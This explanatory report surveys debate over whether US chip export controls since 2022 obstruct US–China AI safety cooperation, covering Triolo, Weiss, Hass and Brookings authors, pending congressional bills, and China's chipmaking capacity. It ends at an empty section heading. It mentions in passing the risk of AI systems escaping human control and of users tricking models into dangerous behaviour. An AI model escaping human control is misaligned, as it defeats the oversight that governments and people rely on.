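# China specialists who argue that US chip export controls hinder AI safety cooperation with China

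## What has the United States restricted, and what could safety cooperation with China consist of?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. Under these chip export controls, sellers need a licence from the US Commerce Department, which often refuses it. Over the same years, both governments have acknowledged that advanced AI could do severe harm, for instance through misuse or systems that escape human control. Some China specialists, among them Paul Triolo, Jessica Chen Weiss and Ryan Hass, argue that the controls make it harder for the two countries to work together on those dangers. Defenders of the controls reply that an American lead gives Beijing a reason to bargain.

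The United States has changed its chip export controls at least once a year since 2022, sometimes loosening them, and "cooperation" can mean anything from a technical workshop to an arms-control treaty. Whether the controls hinder cooperation depends a good deal on which version of the controls and which kind of cooperation is being discussed.

### Why chips can be controlled

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute (the computing power used to train and run a model). Algorithms are hard for governments to control, because papers and code circulate freely and engineers change jobs. Chips are easier to control, because they are physical goods and very few companies can produce the best ones. The American firm Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train large models. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's top products, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier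 of the machines that print their finest features. US firms are also major suppliers of many of the other tools that a chip factory needs. Washington extends its controls to foreign companies in this supply chain partly through its allies and partly through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims jurisdiction over an item made abroad if US technology was used to make it.

Compute governance is the idea that a government can steer AI by controlling or monitoring access to compute. In a much-cited 2024 paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that it is practical to govern AI through compute because large amounts of compute are hard to hide, a supplier can deny it to a buyer, anyone with access can count it, and its supply chain is concentrated. The paper came out after the first controls, but by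 then analysts in Washington had been describing chips as a chokepoint for several years. The same properties would help inspectors check compliance with a treaty, so compute governance doesn't have to be used against a rival.

The official rationale for using it against China is "small yard, high fence", which means tightly protecting a narrow set of technologies. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, traces the phrase to speeches that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave in autumn 2022. Sullivan also said the United States would no longer settle for a fixed lead over China in key technologies and would seek as large a lead as possible.

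Officials justified the restrictions mainly by the military, surveillance and cyber uses of advanced computing. A more speculative argument behind them is that the first country to build AI far beyond human ability would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the others. Triolo, a technology consultant and a critic of the policy, thinks the restrictions have grown to cover whole supply chains. The editor's note to the essay also gives the defenders' argument that if compute may shape future military balances, limiting a rival's access is prudent even at a clear and rising economic cost. In their view, waiting for proof of military use means acting too late.

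### The rules since October 2022

The Commerce Department issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They required licences for chips that exceeded set levels of both calculating speed and chip-to-chip data speed, the two qualities that matter most when thousands of chips train one model together. They also covered tools for Chinese factories that make advanced chips and restricted the help Americans could give those factories. According to Triolo, the thresholds for "advanced" were 16/14 nanometres for logic chips, 128 layers for flash memory and 18 nanometres for working memory.

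Nvidia designed two new chips, the A800 and H800, to stay within the limits. They kept nearly all the calculating power of the chips they replaced but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the department replaced the data-speed test with new limits on performance and on performance per unit of chip area, which covered both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 to meet the new limits. It calculated far more slowly, but its fast memory made it well suited to inference, the running of a finished model, which was becoming a larger part of AI work. In December 2024 the department also restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, and added about 140 names to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled US technology without a licence. Triolo counts over a thousand Chinese firms added to the list since 2022.

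In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework. It would have capped AI chip sales to most of the world, partly to keep China from obtaining chips through third countries. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

Policy towards China itself tightened in 2025 and then loosened. In April the administration sent letters to Nvidia, AMD and Intel requiring licences for chips that it had previously let through, including the H20, with a presumption that it would refuse them. In July Nvidia announced that the government would grant H20 licences, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. In December President Trump said that he would also allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. A Commerce Department rule in January 2026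 permitted these sales subject to case-by-case review, outside testing and a cap on volume.

Triolo notes that the conditions had kept Washington from approving any H200 exports by late February 2026. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by early December, though it still earned $2.4 billion in the previous quarter from less advanced chips sold in China.

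According to MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, the Commerce Department said in the week of 12 November 2026 that it was finalising rules to keep Chinese companies from using restricted chips housed in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and several other countries. The rules were aimed at a large gap in the controls, since Chinese firms could remotely rent chips abroad that they could not buy.

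Nvidia reinstated Huang as CEO on 23 November (ABC News, *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, 2026), but pressure in Washington continued. On 3 December, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He also insisted that the company had complied with the controls (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

### The three bills in the defence bill

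Everything described so far rests on executive decisions, which a president can reverse. Congress is now close to writing part of it into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress has passed this bill every year for more than half a century, so legislators often attach measures to it that might not pass on their own.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. According to Faisal, it would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it contains language against remote access to chips in overseas data centres. To curb smuggling, the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment, mainly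 from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give partner countries 150 days to align their controls with American ones. An earlier version banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened the provision to let ASML do so with US permission.

The bills predate the scandal. By mid-July, Senator Jim Banks had secured a place for the AI Overwatch Act in the Senate's defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Within days, a Chinese embassy spokesperson called on Washington to stop "weaponising" trade and technology (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026), but Congress still had to agree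 on a common text.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Faisal describes Scott as the final lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. On 4 December the compromise text was still unpublished, and neither chamber had voted on it. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, puts the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65 per cent. In the same article, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects that Trump would have to sign the bill because he wants the military spending in it.

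If the 18-month bar becomes law, the president could not offer Beijing Blackwell-class chips in return for safety commitments during that time, unless the final text contains a waiver.

### Four levels of cooperation

AI safety cooperation covers any joint or parallel work by the United States and China to reduce severe AI risks. The possibilities can be ranked by how far each one binds a government.

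The least binding form of cooperation is technical exchange, in which researchers or officials compare ways of testing whether a model is reliable or whether users can trick it into dangerous behaviour. Much of this already happens in unofficial meetings, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety between scientists from both countries. Even this carries some risk, because a good test for bioweapons knowledge, for example, can reveal something about how to obtain that knowledge.

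Incident notification is more demanding, because a government must promptly tell a rival that something has gone wrong, which may embarrass it. Neither side can easily tell when the other has failed to report an incident. MacCarthy reports that in September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed to set up an AI dialogue with a line for such notifications.

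Shared statements of principle are public, high-level political commitments, but they are easy to break. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, and China co-sponsored a US-led United Nations resolution on AI in 2024. That year the two governments also agreed that AI should not control decisions about nuclear weapons. This promise is specific and important, but it included no way to verify compliance.

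A verifiable agreement on what either side may build is far more demanding, because each government must let the other confirm that it is complying. The two countries have no such agreement on AI. Many people think one is possible because of the amount of compute that training large models requires. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of that year, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. A run of that size therefore takes roughly 10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 100 days, a developer needs about 29,000 chips, in buildings that draw tens of megawatts.

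Inspectors could find a site like that. Newer chips lower the number. Inspectors would also need to know roughly how many chips each country has, including smuggled and domestically made ones. Chip controls and a future treaty depend on much the same information, which is one reason the controls' effect on China's own chip industry matters so much to this dispute.

### Where the two countries' documents overlap

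In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground between the two countries in documents written for their domestic audiences. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, ranging from regulations and technical standards to company white papers and model reports. They read these in the original languages, extracted 430 passages, and sorted them by the risk or governance method discussed. Two of them then independently graded the overlap on each topic and settled disagreements by discussion. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that it agreed in part with important differences, and "weak" that most of it showed different understandings or emphases.

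| Overlap | Risks | Governance methods |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency to users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; convening stakeholders |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External auditing; licensing and registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; input controls; liability; pilots and testbeds |

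The two countries agree more about the risks of AI than about how to address them. Technical exchange seems the most promising area for cooperation, since there is at least moderate agreement on reliability, robustness and adversarial testing. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend talks on technical standards for commercial products. They also suggest that the governments could discuss how to keep advanced models out of the hands of non-state actors, because the theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, is a concern in documents from both countries.

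Some of the moderate grades obscure differences. The question in American documents was whether a model makes it easier to build a chemical or biological weapon. A Chinese state-linked institute also tested models on hazardous chemicals, but classified the subject as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography.

The more demanding levels have less support. Input controls, which include restrictions on compute, rank as weak. Compute, which Washington restricts and which a verifiable agreement would probably have to count, is therefore among the topics where the documents overlap least. But "weak" can also mean a difference in emphasis, so the rating doesn't show that Beijing rejects the idea. Siddiqui and colleagues found Chinese draft laws, written by scholars, that would require registration or licences for models above certain thresholds of compute or capability, and they suggest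 such thresholds as a subject for unofficial talks.

The findings are also dated, especially on the American side. Government agencies supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from Biden's executive order, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. Chinese concern, by contrast, seems to have grown. MacCarthy points to an autumn 2026 report by a committee affiliated with China's internet regulator, which discusses the risks of frontier AI in terms close to those Western researchers use.

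## What do Triolo, Weiss, Hass and other Brookings authors actually argue?

Several of these authors think the chip export controls have worsened relations with Beijing or spurred China's own chipmakers, but only Paul Triolo argues at length that the controls obstruct AI safety agreements. Ryan Hass makes parts of that argument, and Jessica Chen Weiss makes a broader one about rivalry with China. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, think safety talks can go ahead whatever happens to the controls.

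### Triolo on how China became the target

Triolo makes his fullest case in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review. In his account, people worried about AI safety were the first to popularise the idea of compute as a strategic chokepoint, and they wanted to prevent misuse of advanced AI in general. Around 2021 and 2022, the focus narrowed to China, as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI or exploit an early lead. Policymakers in Washington had meanwhile become interested in technologies that China could not easily replace, and the October 2022 controls combined the two ideas.

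Triolo puts much of the blame on the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre. One of its major donors was Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the effective altruism movement. Several of the centre's former staff worked on the controls in the Biden White House and Commerce Department.

He objects to using export controls against a country whose companies are among the world's leading AI developers, but not to using them to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. He thinks nobody properly weighed the consequences of extending the controls to China. The change of target matters for cooperation because China could help keep dangerous AI from terrorists but has strong reasons to resist controls aimed at itself.

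A policy can be right even if its backers are a narrow group. The military case for the controls is harder for Triolo to dismiss. He replies that the companies building China's most advanced models are all civilian, with little or no connection to the armed forces. Even if that's true, an army can use a civilian company's model without any formal link to the company, especially if anyone can download the model.

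### The race and the risk to Taiwan

Triolo argues that belief in a decisive strategic advantage turned AI development into a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task. In this race, every Chinese advance is seen as an American loss. Triolo thinks officials in Beijing know about this reasoning but, as of 2025, had probably not thought through its implications.

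He worries most that nobody will know for sure when a company has reached AGI, or how far behind the other country's companies are. A government that believes it is about to lose might strike first, with a cyberattack or a physical attack on the data centres where its rival trains its best models.

Taiwan is the most likely place for this to go wrong, because American AI companies depend on chips that TSMC makes there. Triolo argues that if Beijing came to believe those companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan when it otherwise would not have. Even a mistaken belief could start a war. He also expects both governments to steer compute towards one or two favoured companies as the race tightens. Those companies would become targets, and neither government would want to discuss slowing down.

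The argument is coherent, but the controls are only one part of it. Even without the controls, American companies would be trying to build AGI, and Beijing could still fear the result. The controls add a public American commitment to keeping China behind, and they reduce Chinese access to the chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia.

There is also some doubt about whether Washington created the race. In the podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, Hass (2026) asked two Brookings colleagues the title question, and both said that the idea of a race oversimplifies things. But one of them, R. David Edelman, a former cyber diplomat in the Obama administration, said that Americans mostly use the idea to justify policies they want anyway, whereas in China it is more deeply ingrained. If he is right, easing the controls would do less to calm Beijing than Triolo hopes.

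The other guest, Kyle Chan, thinks the US and China have different goals. In April 2026 he testified to the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) describes a Chinese effort that runs from chips to applications and aims to put AI to use rather than to reach AGI. This makes Beijing somewhat less likely to panic over American AGI, although it could still fear AGI as a weapon without trying to build it.

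### Who gets into the room

Triolo's most direct claim about safety is that US policy has already blocked progress towards international rules for advanced AI. The simpler of his two reasons is that no set of rules can work globally without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. Even people who disagree with him about chips accept something like this. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that people can misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether a company built it in San Francisco or Shenzhen.

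The other reason is that Washington's blacklists keep Chinese organisations out of safety researchers' meetings. Triolo's example is a 2025 meeting in Singapore that produced the Singapore Consensus, an agreed list of research priorities. OpenAI, Anthropic, and Chinese academics and safety researchers took part, but none of the leading Chinese AI companies did. He adds that Washington had by then blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organisations, which made it harder for them to attend international conferences.

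This is thin evidence. Triolo doesn't show that blacklisting kept the companies away from Singapore, and he acknowledges that the Chinese government's position was unclear. Being on the Entity List doesn't bar anyone from a meeting, though it can make hosts and American participants nervous about what they may share.

Some of China's exclusion has nothing to do with chip rules. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) regret that governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 without China. They also describe how Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos model could find unknown software flaws, and held it back from the public. The company let selected organisations, none of them Chinese, use the model to strengthen their defences, and its chief executive refused a Chinese think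 tank's request for access.

Triolo predicted something close to this in his 2025 essay, where he warned that American companies would stop releasing their most advanced systems and that foreign governments would no longer know how close anyone was to AGI. Anthropic's reason, however, was that the model was dangerous, which a safety advocate might well applaud.

### What Triolo would change

His first remedy is an official US–China channel on AI, and on AGI in particular. He thinks the talks should include confidence-building measures, such as easing controls on some inference hardware. Chinese hospitals and factories need a lot of inference to use AI, so Washington would give China something of real economic value without handing over its best training chips. But inference also powers reasoning models and AI agents, which is why Washington restricted Nvidia's H20, as Triolo himself explains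 in The Cairo Review.

He would also revive the summit process that began at Bletchley Park in 2023, with Britain mediating between the United States and China, and bring Chinese companies into the Frontier Model Forum, the American AI companies' safety body. He wants the whole industry to eventually move to open models so that outsiders can see what companies have built. That would make a secret breakthrough less likely. But anyone who downloads an open model can strip out its safeguards, which makes it harder to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists.

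Washington has in a sense tried the inference remedy, by agreeing in mid-2025 to license the H20 again. But Triolo recounts in his 2026 essay on the "small yard" that American officials talked of keeping Chinese developers "addicted" to US technology. Beijing reacted badly and, he thinks, probably told companies not to buy the chip. This was not a fair test, since nobody offered the H20 as a goodwill gesture in safety talks. Still, it suggests that how Washington makes a concession matters a lot, and that Beijing may not want the chips as much as Washington assumes.

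The same 2026 essay is more cautious about cooperation than the earlier one. Triolo writes that narrower controls "could" make Beijing more willing to join talks on AI governance, because they would weaken its impression that American security concerns are a pretext for slowing China's economy. He proposes a threshold that moves with the technology, and suggests counting only Nvidia's Rubin generation or later as cutting-edge. That would exclude the Blackwell chips that the AI Overwatch Act would bar. He would also lift the controls on memory chips. Although he is the most outspoken critic here, he doesn't ask Washington to scrap all export controls, because he accepts that both countries have legitimate security reasons for them.

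By July 2026 Triolo sounded more urgent. Interviewed for Shao's *Paul Triolo on Chinese labs makings chips, SMIC, Huawei* (2026), he said that a race breeds distrust on both sides and rules out collaboration, and that the coming US–China dialogue was the last chance to avoid it. He also credited shared alarm over Mythos with helping to bring about Presidents Trump and Xi's agreement in May to hold that dialogue. They reached the agreement while the controls were still in force, though he would presumably reply that agreeing to talk is easier than collaborating.

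Triolo is a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, where he leads on technology policy. He told Shao that he works with clients across the AI industry every day, which gives him a close view of the supply chain. But he also works for an industry in which many companies lose sales because of the controls, and he discusses those losses at length in his essays.

### Weiss on rivalry in general

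Jessica Chen Weiss, a professor of China studies at Johns Hopkins University, worked on policy planning at the State Department in 2021 and 2022. In *The China Trap*, Weiss (2022) argues that the United States has become so preoccupied with countering China that it risks losing sight of its own interests and values. She expects this course to steadily worsen relations, increase the danger of catastrophic conflict, and damage American democracy. She also sees good reasons for concern about Beijing, including its repression in Xinjiang and Hong Kong and its military build-up.

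The essay came out in August 2022, seven weeks before the first broad chip controls, so it could not have assessed them. In *The Case Against the China Consensus*, Weiss (2024) complained that Washington was pursuing open-ended competition without defining success. She wrote that fear of seeming disloyal had led companies, researchers and students to pull back from work that had long supported American scientific leadership.

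Weiss comes closest to discussing cooperation in *The Perils of Estrangement*, a reply she wrote with James Steinberg to writers who wanted a much harder line on China. They warn that such a policy would produce a Chinese leadership "unwilling to cooperate on shared concerns" and stronger at home, because its leaders could appeal to nationalism against a hostile America.

Triolo's argument relies on much the same mechanism, but applying it to chips requires showing that Beijing sees the controls as hostile in this sense and withholds cooperation on AI safety in response. Weiss's argument is about the overall direction of American policy, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a finding about chip controls and AI safety.

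### Hass and his colleagues at Brookings

Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, addresses the controls directly in a short contribution to Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* (2025). He argues that they failed to hold back China's progress and instead spurred a national campaign for self-reliance. He concedes that China wanted self-reliance long before October 2022, but thinks the controls made the campaign larger and faster.

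His point about Taiwan differs from Triolo's and doesn't depend on AGI. Washington might one day have deterred an attack on Taiwan by threatening to cut off China's chips, but it can't threaten to cut off the best ones because it already has. American companies still sell less advanced chips in China, so Washington keeps some leverage, but threatening to stop those sales would be a weaker deterrent.

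Hass says joint steps to limit harmful uses of AI could help stabilise relations. He warns that if leaders on both sides see AI only as a race, they will treat every move by the other as a threat. Triolo has a stronger version of the same worry. Hass doesn't say that the controls have made Beijing refuse an agreement.

Hass's earlier work suggests he thought talks could succeed with the controls in place. In January 2024 he and Graham Webster, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, proposed an agenda for the official AI dialogue that Biden and Xi had recently announced. *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, published by Brookings, recommends discussing military uses of AI, data sharing and labels for AI-generated content. Webster and Hass acknowledge that Beijing is unhappy about the chip controls, but call any attempt to settle them in this dialogue a "nonstarter". They also advise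 Washington not to raise China's domestic surveillance, because they think doing so would lead the talks into a dead end.

Three months later, in *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, Hass and Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, described the unofficial talks that Brookings had held with Tsinghua University for five years. They wrote that the participants had agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and had begun a shared glossary of military AI terms. The article doesn't mention chip controls. The group held its ninth meeting in February 2024, sixteen months after the first broad controls, so those controls didn't end unofficial exchange. Experts in such talks also risk less than officials do, because they cannot commit their governments.

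In the June 2026 podcast, Hass asked his guests whether the controls were working but did not give his own view. Chan said they were slowing Chinese laboratories in the near term but also motivating China to build a complete chip industry. He wants the United States to keep a lead in some narrow areas, such as cyber capabilities, and warns that separating the two countries' AI industries too crudely could backfire. Edelman wondered whether American restrictions had strengthened the economic nationalists in Beijing, who might otherwise have lacked support for such an expensive programme, but said we may never know. Neither guest blamed the controls for a lack of safety cooperation, though Edelman called for hard conversations about how AI could turn a military accident into a war.

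Among the Brookings scholars, Melanie Sisson comes closest to Triolo. In the 2025 Brookings collection, she compares US–China relations before October 2022 to a boulder rolling slowly downhill, and says the controls pushed it "over a cliff". She suggests that a less confrontational policy might allow the two countries to manage AI risks together, especially military ones.

Sisson also thinks that further controls would do much less harm to relations, because China has already adjusted to export controls. This implies that the chip measures now before Congress would harm relations less than critics fear, but would also slow China less than their sponsors hope.

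### Can safety talks leave chips out?

MacCarthy and Schonander published their proposal in July 2026, when the two governments had agreed to a dialogue but not yet on its form. They want the two sides to exchange technical methods rather than negotiate. Each government would explain how it tests models for a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, help with building weapons, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. Each would then adopt whatever safeguards it thought sensible for its own reasons.

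Neither side would be making concessions, so Washington would have no reason to offer chips in return. MacCarthy and Schonander say the United States shouldn't even consider trading access to more powerful chips for Chinese limits on open models. They also oppose using the talks as another way to hold back Chinese AI. They don't say whether the controls work, because their proposal doesn't depend on it. In *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, MacCarthy nonetheless hopes that a dialogue that starts with sharing information could lead both countries away from an all-out contest for supremacy.

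Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, agrees with MacCarthy and Schonander that chips should stay off the agenda. But in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he calls for maximum pressure through export controls alongside a narrow safety dialogue. He also wants the talks to lead to some constraints on Chinese AI development, an arms-control goal that MacCarthy and Schonander reject.

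MacCarthy and Schonander think Triolo expects too much as well. He hopes the dialogue will set up a way to manage crises, with agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and model theft. They would leave red lines until gradual confidence-building has restored "a minimum level of trust". So they agree with Triolo that trust is missing, and disagree mainly about how much the two countries can do without it. Their argument is persuasive for technical exchange, but it doesn't show that a verifiable agreement, which would require each side to open its data centres to the other, could survive alongside the controls.

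Beijing would also have to accept the separation. When the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans brought technical experts, while the Chinese sent foreign policy officials who, according to the Carnegie Endowment, wanted the controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander blame this mismatch and recommend that each side send both senior officials and technical experts. That would help only if the Chinese officials had come to talk about chips because they lacked technical expertise, not because Beijing cared about chips.

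### Are export controls themselves "AI safety"?

Some American researchers count export controls as safety work because fewer advanced chips in the world would mean fewer dangerous AI systems. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks counting them this way does harm, and she objects to the label in a post titled *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"*. In *Bridge or Border*, she argues more generally that forcing scientists to choose between the United States and China will weaken the world's defences against shared threats.

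*Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a published reply to Qian, summarises her case. She describes American researchers who tell Chinese colleagues about their work on export controls, or even expect help with it, as though anyone who cares about AI safety must support the controls. She argues that Americans damage the cause of AI safety, in China and elsewhere, by treating it as the same thing as export controls. A Chinese researcher who hears "safety" used for a policy of withholding chips from China has reason to wonder what else Americans mean by it.

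Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, has expressed a concern similar to hers. According to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review, it warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. The account's view is not necessarily the government's, but if officials share the suspicion, it would affect even technical exchanges that leave chips out.

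The reply's author, who works on export controls, accepts much of this, acknowledging that controls create winners and losers and that Americans shouldn't expect the losers to welcome them. But the author maintains that limiting the spread of powerful AI reduces the risk of catastrophe, even if some people resent it. The author also argues that containment and engagement can proceed together if different organisations handle them. For example, a think tank such as RAND can work on controls while a group such as Concordia AI talks to Chinese laboratories. The author compares this with nuclear policy, where governments try to stop the spread of weapons while cooperating on reactor safety.

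The division of labour is plausible for research groups but harder for governments, since the US Commerce Department both issues the chip controls and houses the federal centre that tests AI models. The nuclear comparison is also loose, because non-proliferation is meant to keep weapons from states that lack them, but China already builds advanced AI.

The reply's author concedes one major point to Qian, that stopping China from developing frontier models hampers engagement unnecessarily, because current models seem well below the threshold for "dangerous". Mythos has since made that judgement about current models hard to defend. As a compromise, the author suggests ending chip sales to China but giving Chinese companies broad access to computing power over the internet, with checks for dangerous uses. Washington is moving the other way, with the Commerce Department's planned rules and the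 AI Overwatch Act both targeting remote access.

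## Have the controls made China more self-reliant, and would that make agreements harder to verify?

The controls have probably brought Chinese chipmakers more money and customers but made it harder for them to produce good chips in large numbers. The critics have hardly discussed whether China would be harder to hold to an AI agreement if it made its own chips.

### State money before and after 2022

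Beijing invests in chips mainly through a state fund known as the Big Fund. It began in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, raised a second round of 204 billion in 2019, and raised a third of 344 billion (about $47 billion) in May 2024. The largest round came after the October 2022 controls, but the second was already almost 50 per cent larger than the first. DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund* (2026) gives the fund's goals as 40 per cent self-sufficiency in chips by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. China missed the 2020 goal by a wide margin.

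The critics claim that the controls sped up China's move toward self-reliance. This is hard to test against earlier years because Washington had already cut off Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, in 2019. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Huawei then replaced its American suppliers. One of Huawei's recent phones had 33 Chinese components and five foreign ones.

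CSIS also argues that the later controls changed what Beijing funds. The government used to spend mostly on factories because it assumed Western technology would stay available, and it now spends heavily on research as well. This shift is better evidence for the critics than the size of the Big Fund, which was growing anyway.

China's chip industry keeps attracting new money, and from more sources. In June 2026 a group of chip companies launched a 3.91 billion yuan fund (Cao, *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund*, 2026). A month later the insurer China Life promised 4.999 billion yuan to another fund (Li, *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy*, 2026). Both amounts are tiny compared with the Big Fund, which in June became the third-largest shareholder in SMIC, China's biggest contract chipmaker (Cao, *China's Big Fund becomes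 SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*, 2026). In September the government made "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" the top priority of its 2026–30 plan for electronics manufacturing (People's Daily Online, *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan*, 2026).

### Captive customers

Chinese chipmakers had long lacked customers as well as money. A Chinese AI company had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software while it could buy from Nvidia. A shortage of Nvidia chips could change this, according to the research group Epoch AI. Laboratories that have to use Huawei's chips find faults in its software, and Huawei fixes them, making it easier for the next laboratory to use. Epoch thinks this process has barely started, and notes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can.

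Beijing also creates demand for Chinese suppliers through government orders. According to Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, it has told data centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half of their tools domestically.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued its planned rule on remote access, which also tightened the requirements for the outside factories that make and package chips for Chinese designers. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reports that within days two of those designers, Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame, pointed to their domestic suppliers, and a third, Biren, said it had already replaced the relevant foreign parts and services. The companies had investors to reassure, and shares in Biren and Iluvatar fell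 to record lows. An industry analyst told Yicai that the rule could hurt the designers in the short term but speed up China's own advanced manufacturing.

### How many chips China can make

Huawei shipped about 507,000 AI chips in 2024, according to an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported by The Decoder. Epoch puts Huawei's production at 800,000 in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026. Many of those chips contain foreign parts, so the totals overstate how far China has replaced foreign suppliers. Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies, the central pieces of silicon in the chips, from TSMC, and CSIS describes how Huawei used shell companies to order about two million.

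High-bandwidth memory, which is also under US controls, is now the tightest constraint. Epoch's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 production shows how few of the chips use a Chinese version of it:

| Huawei chip | Estimated units, 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, from stockpiles |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
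| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Factory capacity is less of a problem than it was. In 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of that year to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei has to share that capacity with rivals such as Cambricon, which is aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei chip, compared with three at TSMC for similar technology, according to an estimate cited by Tom's Hardware. In September Huawei brought forward its plans for new chips but admitted that supply couldn't keep up, as Peddie reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

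China's progress in chipmaking tools is uneven. In March 2026, the Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled a machine for bonding layers of chips together, and Huawei has launched its own toolmaking company, SiCarrier. But Epoch doesn't expect China to produce advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's finest features, until after 2030. Without them, SMIC fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does.

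Epoch converts each company's chips into the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same calculating speed on paper. Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 2026 production is equivalent to 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia. The gap between the countries is different, because Nvidia sells worldwide and Chinese companies also smuggle in chips and rent others abroad. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch roughly estimates that Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, which is below Nvidia's 2026 production.

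The restrictions on selling AI chips seem to have increased demand for Chinese ones, as the critics say, while the restrictions on tools and memory have limited how many China can make. Triolo's proposal to lift the controls on memory would therefore take customers from Chinese memory makers, but it would also let Huawei build many more AI chips.

### What happened when Washington offered the H200

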